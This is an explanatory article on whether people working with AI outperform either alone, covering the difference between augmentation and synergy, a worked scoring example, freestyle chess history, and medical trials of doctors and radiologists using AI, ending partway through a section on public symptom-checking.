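# Do people working with AI beat either alone? Hybrid performance, AI errors and how to check for them

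## The claim that people with AI beat either alone, and how it is tested

A human-AI team is a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produce one answer or piece of work together. Examples are a radiologist reading a scan with a diagnostic program and a student using a chatbot to answer a factual question. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers run experiments to test whether these teams do better work than either the person or the AI does alone.

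Many people believe that it does, at least for now. Their view has three parts:

1. At present, a person working with AI does better than the person alone and better than the AI alone.
2. AI systems still make mistakes often enough that people need to check what they produce.
3. People should therefore not yet drop their other sources of information, such as search engines, reference works and human experts.

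The words "at present", "still" and "yet" matter because each experiment tests one AI system, one group of people and one kind of task, and the next system may be much better.

Many people expect humans working with AI to do better than either alone. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2026), in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, describes this expectation as part of a widely held picture of how people will work in future. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of experiments, points out that most people assume this without saying so, because if they didn't assume it, they would use whichever of the two was better.

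In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described software engineering as being in a "centaur phase" that may be "very brief", perhaps a few years, as Axios reported in *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*. The centaur of Greek myth is half human and half horse, and the comparison is with chess, where a player with a computer's help could once beat any computer playing alone. On this view, an engineer working with an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) now outperforms either alone. Chess programs later surpassed the human-computer pair too, and Amodei used this as a precedent for what comes next in software engineering, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, which summarises a Business Insider report.

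Amodei was speaking only of software, and he runs a company that sells coding agents. A precedent from chess is also not evidence of how programmers perform today. His statement is still useful because it can be proved wrong. It names a field and a period, and it implies that the person working with the AI still adds something.

The advice to check AI output and keep using other sources comes largely from the companies that make it. Sundar Pichai, who heads Google's parent company Alphabet, said in November 2025 that AI models are "prone to errors" and that people should use them alongside other tools, the BBC reported in *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*. In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* still told users to treat the chatbot as "a first draft, not a final source" and to verify quotations, data and references. OpenAI's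 *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* gives families much the same warning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that OpenAI would keep recommending a double-check until its models were provably more reliable than a human expert "across all domains", according to The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*. The newspaper put the error rate of GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, at about one answer in ten.

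Companies have little reason to exaggerate their products' faults, so the warnings deserve some weight. But a general warning also protects the seller when something goes wrong, and keeping it takes no effort. Turley's condition is also strict. If a model outdid experts in medicine, law and accounting but fell short in one other field, the advice would still apply to all four.

Some of the three beliefs can also be true while others are false. An AI system may get a fifth of its answers wrong, and so need checking, but if the person who checks it changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the team will do worse than the AI alone. Another source may also help where a person's own judgement does not. Someone who knows nothing about Portuguese tax law will not improve a chatbot's answer by thinking hard about it, but may well improve it by reading the statute.

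### Augmentation and synergy

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues distinguished two results that people conflate in ordinary conversation. *Augmentation* means a human-AI team does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Some researchers use the word "complementarity" for synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it over a set of cases with known answers. Let L stand for the error that each party makes on the whole set. The team achieves complementarity when

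L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) },

that is, when its error is smaller than the smaller of the other two.

The claim that teams beat either alone is a claim about synergy. To test it, an experimenter needs three scores on the same questions, marked in the same way: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Suppose a study measures only people's scores, which are 70 without the AI and 77 with it. The experimenter can correctly report augmentation, but can't tell from these two scores whether there was synergy. If the AI alone would have scored 65, the team beat both its members, but if the AI would have scored 80, the team scored three points lower than the AI alone.

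Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. Working with the AI made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone.

Most studies leave that number out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI, the kind of system that produces text, images or code. As of October 26, 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons between teams and people alone, from 451 experiments. Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. More than nine in ten can therefore show augmentation and cannot show synergy. (Where the researchers could test for synergy, the average result was negative, as it had been in their 2024 review, although *Human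 learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the earlier studies, found that most of them neglected design features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their answers turned out.)

Studies sometimes have good reason to leave out a score for the AI alone. For a quiz or a set of scans, that score is easy to get by running the same system on the same material and marking the output. But the 2024 review notes that there may be work which a person or an AI system can do only with the other's help, and then no solo score exists. Many experimenters also set out to learn whether a tool helps its users, and for that purpose people alone are the right comparison. It is a mistake, though, to take such a study as proof that the person was needed.

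Nobody can tell whether the person or the AI is better alone until someone has marked their answers. Ferrario and colleagues stress that a person making a decision does not have the correct answer, and so cannot tell at the time whether the team is beating its members. A decision-maker can have a record of earlier cases of the same kind, but that record becomes outdated when the developer updates the AI or the cases change.

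### A worked example with 100 questions

An invented case shows how a team can score above or below the better of its two members. A person and an AI answer the same 100 questions, which have known answers. Alone, the AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70. Both are right on 58 questions, only the AI on 22, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. When they work as a team, the person writes down an answer, looks at the AI's answer, and hands in one of the two.

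The choice matters only on the 34 questions where exactly one of them is right. Someone who chose correctly on all 34 would score 58 + 12 + 22 = 92, well above the AI. So synergy is possible, but whether the team achieves it depends on how well the person chooses.

Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, have exactly the same knowledge, so each scores 70 unaided and they get the same questions right. They respond differently when the AI disagrees. On the 12 questions where the AI is wrong and they are right, Anna keeps her answer 6 times and Ben keeps his 9 times. On the 22 questions where the AI is right and they are wrong, Anna keeps her answer 9 times and Ben keeps his 4 times.

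| Who is right before the choice | Questions | Person alone | AI alone | Anna with AI | Ben with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 0 | 22 | 13 | 18 |
| Only the person | 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right answers** | **100** | **70** | **80** | **77** | **85** |

Anna's 77 is augmentation without synergy, because it is seven points higher than her own score but three points lower than the AI's. Ben's 85 is synergy. A team's score is the AI's score, plus the number of AI errors the person corrects, minus the number of correct AI answers the person rejects. That gives 80 + 6 − 9 = 77 for Anna and 80 + 9 − 4 = 85 for Ben.

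A person can choose between their own answers and the AI's better than chance and still score lower than the AI alone. If Anna tossed a coin on each of the 34 disputed questions, she would score 75 on average. If she took the AI's answer every time, she would be right on 22 of them and score 80. Her own judgement was right on 19, a little better than the coin but worse than always taking the AI's answer. To beat the AI, she would have to choose correctly on at least 23 of the 34, or about two in three.

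The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person ends with the right answer. The AI is wrong on 20 questions. Anna ends with the right answer on 6 of them, a catch rate of 30%, and Ben on 9, or 45%. A *wrongful override* is a case in which the person replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Of the AI's 80 correct answers, Anna wrongly overrides 9 and Ben 4. Anna's team does worse than the AI alone because her 9 wrongful overrides outnumber her 6 catches. This happens even though she overrides only 11% of the AI's correct answers and catches 30% of its errors, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

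A total score hides how many rescues and overrides produced it. A team could also reach 85 with 5 rescues and no overrides, or with 12 rescues and 7 overrides. Someone training the staff would want to know which, because the first team trusts the AI too readily and the second trusts it too little. Studies that report rescues and overrides separately are therefore more useful.

*Error overlap* is the extent to which two judges get the same cases wrong. Here both are wrong on 8 questions, slightly more than the 6 expected if their errors were unrelated (20% of the 30 that the person gets wrong). Even with individual scores fixed at 70 and 80, the overlap determines the highest score that choosing between their answers can achieve. If all 20 of the AI's errors were among the person's 30, the person would have nothing to contribute, and perfect choice would score 80, the same as the AI alone.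 If none of them were, perfect choice would score 100.

A team can exceed this limit if it may give an answer that neither member first proposed. Ferrario and colleagues count this as part of what separates real collaboration from choosing one member's answer. Two people estimating a price, for instance, can average their figures, and a doctor who finds that a program disagrees may think again and reach a third diagnosis. In the example, the team can correctly answer the 8 questions that both members got wrong only by finding a new answer.

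*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may account for the 6 questions on which Anna knew the right answer and gave it up, though the count alone cannot prove it, since she may have checked carefully and found the AI's wrong answer persuasive. Automation bias lowers the catch rate. A person who accepts everything catches no errors, overrides nothing and gets the same score as the AI, which is three points higher than Anna's. Telling her to be more suspicious would help only if she became suspicious mainly of the AI's wrong answers, and her 9 wrongful overrides give little reason to expect that. In the research they reviewed, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some people relied too heavily on AI suggestions and some disregarded them, and the same person can do both.

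### When the most accurate option is not the best one

A team can be worth using even if it does not give the most accurate answers. When a person working alone is most accurate, the team may still be faster and cheaper. A firm may sensibly prefer 88 right answers from the team in an hour to 90 from an expert in a day.

Adding a person to an AI system that is already more accurate will usually slow it down, so the argument for doing so rests on law and responsibility, not speed. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as an appropriate measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Ferrario and colleagues note that in medicine and the courts, the human expert remains accountable for the final decision. A hospital might therefore choose Anna's 77 over the AI's 80 because somebody must answer for the result. That can be a good decision, but the hospital should know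 that it would be accepting three more wrong answers in every hundred in exchange for accountability.

Even when a team achieves synergy, the gain may not justify the effort. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual test ignores the size of both. If Ben spends ten minutes on each of the 100 questions, he works for nearly seventeen hours to get five extra right answers, or more than three hours for each. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but it is far too much for sorting customer emails. The test is also purely relative, so a team with 30 right answers in 100 passes if its members score 20 and 25 alone. And an average over all cases may hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse than the AI alone.

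## Chess players with engines

Chess made human-computer teams famous, and Amodei's centaur comes from it. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue 3½–2½, after beating it 4–2 the year before. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, wrote that he was champion during the "critical years in which computers challenged, then surpassed, human chess players".

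In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player consults a chess program, known as an engine, and then decides the move. He and Veselin Topalov played the first match that June in León, Spain, and drew 3–3. The match could not show whether a player with an engine was better than an engine alone, because no engine played without a human partner.

*Freestyle chess*, which began with a tournament in August 2004, let engines play alone. Entrants could also form teams, run several engines at once or ask a grandmaster (a player with the game's highest title) for advice. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and most of the evidence for human-computer teams in chess comes from them.

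Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of the eight in June 2005 under the name ZackS, using three ordinary computers. Their American ratings were 1685 and just under 1400. Grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in their games. In the final, the pair beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½–1½, although he had help from engines and a colleague rated above 2600, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

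Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine in Abu Dhabi, did not reach the quarter-finals of the Freestyle tournament. Its developers, including Günes and Lutz, put its rating above 3000. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the scores after eight rounds: 6½ for ZackS, 4 for a 32-processor Hydra with some human help, and 3½ for a 16-processor Hydra playing alone.

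*AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process proved superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is weak evidence for this, especially since three of the four games in the final were draws and a single game decided it. Cramton and Stephen were weak players, but they were experienced with engines, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the same server.

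Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, also beat Hydra. His match against the 16-processor version began in September 2004, according to *Nickel - Hydra*, his notes on one of the games. He won both games in about six months, then drew a third against the 32-processor version in December 2005. He could consult other engines throughout.

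In Lutzenberger's interview *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Nickel explained that Hydra's speed did not help in quiet positions, and that when its assessment was wrong, deeper calculation did not correct it. He therefore thought Michael Adams, a leading British grandmaster who was about to play Hydra without an engine, might draw the match or even win it. Adams lost 5½–½. Knowing Hydra's weaknesses was apparently not enough without an engine to check the tactics.

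### What the person did

Engines of that period searched possible moves to a limited depth and scored each resulting position in hundredths of a pawn. Their searches missed anything beyond that depth, a fault known as the horizon effect. Two engines often recommended different moves because they scored the same position differently.

Cramton and Stephen worked around both faults. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe choosing up to about three candidate moves, analysing different ones separately, then comparing the engines' evaluations of those that looked strong. They knew from experience which kinds of position each engine misjudged. In the deciding game of the final, nearly every engine recommended a small pawn move at move 23. They moved the queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen to make progress, and won.

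A person could also steer the game towards positions that engines handled badly. In the 2005 quarter-finals, the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a weaker computer, played Dieb Fritz, the only unaided machine at that stage. By move 17 Dieb Fritz had fixed two of its pawns on squares of the same colour as its bishop, which restricted the bishop. This weakness is minor in the middle of a game but serious at the end, when few other pieces remain. Kosyrev exchanged pieces for about twenty moves, reached such an ending and won. The commentator in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) wondered whether Kosyrev had foreseen the ending at move 17, and thought no computer could have.

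The person also decided where to spend computing time. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives an example from a later tournament that he directed. Erdogan Günes had a winning attack, but several engines rated its first move as no better than a draw. He trusted their first evaluation, chose another move and missed the win. This looks like automation bias in a player who knew engines well. In tests afterwards, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the move even slightly above the others, while the engine Stockfish took three minutes. When the tester entered the first few moves of the attack by hand, Stockfish found the decisive rook sacrifice in about half a minute.

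### Teams against unaided engines

No event compared teams and engines under equal conditions. The León matches used equal computers but had no unaided engine, and the freestyle tournaments had unaided engines but let entrants use any hardware. ChessBase pointed out that six of the eight quarter-finalists in 2005 were titled players with computers, and concluded that such teams were generally much stronger than unaided machines. But it did not say how many of the 43 entrants were unaided machines, and few of them may have qualified because few entered.

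Engines sometimes won, too. Hydra won the second tournament, in April 2006, by a full point, under the name its owners had used a year earlier for the version that played alone. This conflicts with the claim in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) that human-computer teams consistently took first place between 2005 and 2008.

Move quality is a better guide to playing strength than the list of winners. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used a later engine to judge the moves in three freestyle finals and in games between leading engines of the same years, and converted the errors into ratings. They repeated the calculation without the moves after move 60, because engines playing alone had much longer games.

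| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

With a lead of 121 rating points, the teams would score about 67% against the engines of their day, or 58% with the 56-point lead that remains after the cut. Even the smaller lead may overstate the teams' advantage. The finalists were the best of a large field and could use several computers each, while every engine in the comparison ran on one core of an ordinary machine, though with more time per game.

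Regan's larger 2013 comparison, the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covered all eight tournaments. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often moves matched a strong later engine's choice, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'. The match rate may favour them unfairly. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle players, like humans on their own, steered into positions with fewer reasonable moves, where the best one is easier to find.

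Regan and colleagues concluded from the 2013 ratings that teams no longer had a lead over engines. But the ratings show that engines had nearly caught up with the teams of five years earlier. They do not show how a 2013 team using 2013 engines would have done, and nobody had held a comparable freestyle tournament since 2008.

In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, thirty entrants played 29 rounds. After 18 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between human-engine teams and unaided engines. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53½ to 42½. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. The teams also had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. Against one private engine running on powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

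Nickel also listed disadvantages of having a human on the team. People made operating mistakes and took time to handle the software, while an engine playing alone kept calculating during its opponent's turn. A team led by the English player Anson Williams won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20½ points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Molina, who finished sixth, thought that other reports had overlooked how much blunders and missed games affected the result (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, 2014). In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best human-computer team came third.

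The teams were therefore probably ahead from 2005 to 2008, slightly ahead at most in 2014, and no longer ahead by 2017. Published accounts differ more widely on how long the advantage lasted. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen's view that the period "lasted barely a decade" and would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue. *AI in Chess* dates it from 1998 to about 2014. Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines, which would extend the period to nearly twenty years. The accounts differ partly because some count from 1998, when Kasparov invented advanced chess, although there is little evidence that teams beat unaided engines before 2005.

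### Correspondence chess since then

In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people could contribute for longer. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes two of his earlier wins in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one, a published opening guide and the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw. Edwards had found another move before the game, which led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In the other, played in 2017, he prepared a move that at first glance appears to lose a piece.

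Edwards thinks that engines based on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions instead of following hand-written rules, have since removed most such chances. He finished a strong tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. In the world final he had only two more, and one of his wins there came from an opponent's clerical error. He suggests that the main hope left for a human is slow manoeuvring while the pawns are locked in place. He tried this in the final and took 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn one square. The rest of his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but the rules allow a draw after 50, so he changed course and drew.

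*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were ending in draws in November 2025. In the 2014 freestyle tournament, the draw rate was about 67%. At a 98% draw rate, a player who won every other game would still score only 51%. Organisers were about to test a system that scores draws differently, partly according to which player has more material left.

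With so many draws, a person has little chance to improve the result, but the draws do not prove that the person adds nothing. Both players have engines, and a correspondence tournament has no engine playing alone for comparison. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, two good engines will usually draw whether or not a person helps.

### From chess to other work

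Combining chess engines can improve play even when no person chooses between them. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), recalls that the human's main job had been to choose between programs that disagreed. He points to a system from Google DeepMind researchers that combines up to ten versions of a chess program with different strategies and switches between them automatically. It played better than the original program alone.

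Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this choice by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with an engine called Leela, and having a third program choose whenever the two disagreed. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, scoring 40% and 35% against a common opponent, the pair scored up to 54%. As stronger versions of Leela were used, the gain shrank and then disappeared. A chooser that could simulate the rest of the game, which no real player can do, still gained from Maia's advice. Maia was still right on a few important moves, but the realistic choosers could not identify them. A person working with a much better AI system faces the same problem in any field.

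How long the advantage lasted in chess is weak evidence of how long it will last elsewhere. Branwen estimated that it lasted a year at most in Go, which computers mastered later. A commenter on his remarks objected that games with limited options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other human activities. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had drawn general lessons from chess while those lessons were encouraging. The objection is still sound, and it applies to both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

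Chess engines also have a public record of their strength, which few other AI systems have. The rules stay the same, every game has a clear result, and engines play one another in regular championships. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports on a 100-game final between two engines. Even with this record, it is hard to say to within five years when adding a human to an engine stopped helping. In work where people disagree about what counts as a good result, the change could go unnoticed for longer.

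In one respect, chess understates what people can add, because the engine already has all the information that matters to the next move. A doctor may learn something from talking to a patient that the scan doesn't show, and a programmer may know what a customer meant by a badly written request. Such knowledge can help even when the AI reasons better, provided the person recognises when it matters.

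## Doctors with diagnostic AI

Unlike chess organisers, medical researchers have run randomised trials comparing doctors with and without AI on the same kinds of case. Some trials also score the AI alone. In the four main designs, a doctor consults a chatbot about a written case, a radiologist sees an AI program's prediction next to a scan, a screening service uses AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan, or a member of the public asks a chatbot about symptoms.

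### Doctors consulting a chatbot

The best-known trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), took place in November and December 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six case descriptions. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works and search engines, and the other half had only the usual sources.

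The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs through six cases, and with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors had to write their own prompts, and most had little practice, as 29 of the 50 used such chatbots less than once a month, had tried one once, or had never used one.

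*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better way of working would close the gap. It used a version of GPT-4 set up to read the whole case, make its own diagnosis, and point out where that differed from the doctor's. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 doctors used it on cases from the same set. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. Without AI, the score was 75%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, but that average included only 30 answers, too few to show a real difference from the teams.

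The researchers instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs that its analysis followed the doctor's answer anyway. This was a flaw in the design, because the model cannot correct a doctor's errors if it repeats them.

A newer model outperformed the doctors using it by a wider margin. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. The others first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their final answers included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

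On 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these after seeing GPT-5's answer. The other 93 were wrongful overrides, in which the doctor saw the right answer but still finished with a wrong one. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. These doctors therefore ended up with far more wrong answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The gain from AI may be smaller in ordinary practice, because the doctors in the comparison group had no reference works to consult.

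Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) concluded that AI helps clinicians detect abnormalities in images but does not help them reason through open-ended cases. The conclusion about open-ended cases rests only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and most other trials with written cases found that AI did help. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, those with GPT-4o did better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 American doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about treatment and next steps. The largest gain was in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Bentegeac and colleagues give its scores as 71.4% with a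 chatbot and 42.6% without.

GPT-5.4 is the newest model that researchers have tested with doctors in this way. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later extended) describes an April 2026 trial with 101 American general doctors. The cases came from real requests for a specialist's advice. Specialists had rated every plausible action in each case, from ordering a test to prescribing a drug, for how much it would help or harm the patient. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful ones, and mistakes that could cause severe harm counted more.

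Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than leading AI models working alone. When they used the chatbot, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the chatbot's recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the recommendations alone, because each included things the other lacked. Synergy was therefore possible compared with the chatbot as these doctors used it. But the combined plans might not have beaten AI at its best, since a model can score higher when it receives a full, well-written request than it does in a short conversation.

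The same paper shows why nobody should follow such advice blindly. Across 20 general models and four specialised medical tools, the recommendations had the potential for severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Omissions are hard to catch because a reader can check every line of a plan, find each one correct and still not notice what is missing.

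#### Trials with real patients

Written cases give the doctor all the relevant facts in advance. Two African trials tested AI with patients in the room, and the results were weaker. In 16 Kenyan clinics, an AI tool built into the patient record did not significantly change how often treatment failed within 14 days, according to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026). However, reviewers rated the diagnostic notes and treatment plans as better. Most primary care patients recover regardless of the treatment plan, so a modest improvement in plans may be hard to detect from failure rates.

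*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of a chatbot in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan, read the chatbot's comments and revised the plan if they wished. A doctor at the clinic then saw the same patient independently, and laboratory tests checked for common diseases. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But on average, their revised plans were no closer to the doctor's than their drafts, and they detected no more of the diseases. They were only slightly more likely to follow advice that matched the doctor's decision than advice that did not.

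### Radiologists shown AI predictions

Doctors may misread or skip a chatbot's paragraphs of advice. Radiologists also have trouble using AI predictions, even though radiology programs usually give a single number for each possible finding. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without background information about the patient that the AI lacked. The background information made their readings more accurate, but on average the AI predictions did not.

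The AI was good enough to help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described the experiment in a talk reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI was better than 78% of 227 radiologists at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it, and better than 90% at giving probabilities close to the truth.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing gain to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own impression even though both came largely from the same image, which is known as correlation neglect. The average also combined gains and losses that cancelled out. According to Rajpurkar, AI helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

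The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested a similar idea on part of the same data, 324 X-rays read by 159 radiologists. A rule assigned each X-ray to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an assisted radiologist. When the radiologists' time cost nothing, the rule scored 0.025 higher than the best fixed policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the cost of their time rose, the rule gave more cases to the AI alone, and eventually all of them. People and AI together can therefore be more accurate than the AI alone on these scans, but the gain was small and came from dividing up the cases.

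Radiologists also reject AI findings in everyday hospital work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The hospital system introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time, but when it found one, they agreed only 84% of the time. In the first year with AI, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and the rate later fell. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it properly. Agreement rates can't show which explanation is correct because they don't measure whether the AI or the radiologist was right.

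### Dividing the work in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested using AI to set how many radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that standard or a system in which a program, Transpara 1.7, first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

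Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard method. The number of readings fell by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, and the rate of false alarms did not rise.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, there were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the new system was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The AI group also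 had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of all the cancers detected then or later, compared with 73.8% without AI. This improvement is real but may overstate the benefit of AI. Radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening, but their patients had only 11 fewer cancers diagnosed over the next two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger. Others might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

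The trial cannot show whether the radiologists were still necessary, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* provides some evidence from past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If a clinic had used that version to clear every woman with a lower score, it would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5%, so about half as many cancers would have depended on a human reader.

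AI also helps doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In one trial that Sánchez reviewed, with 685 patients, a program that highlighted suspicious areas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small. AI helps more reliably here than when it offers a complete diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be because doctors can check a highlighted area quickly, but notes that no trial has tested this explanation.

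### Members of the public asking about symptoms

People without medical training gained least from AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 British adults on everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, between August and October 2024. They had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Some used an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

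When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

The conversations show two points at which information was lost:

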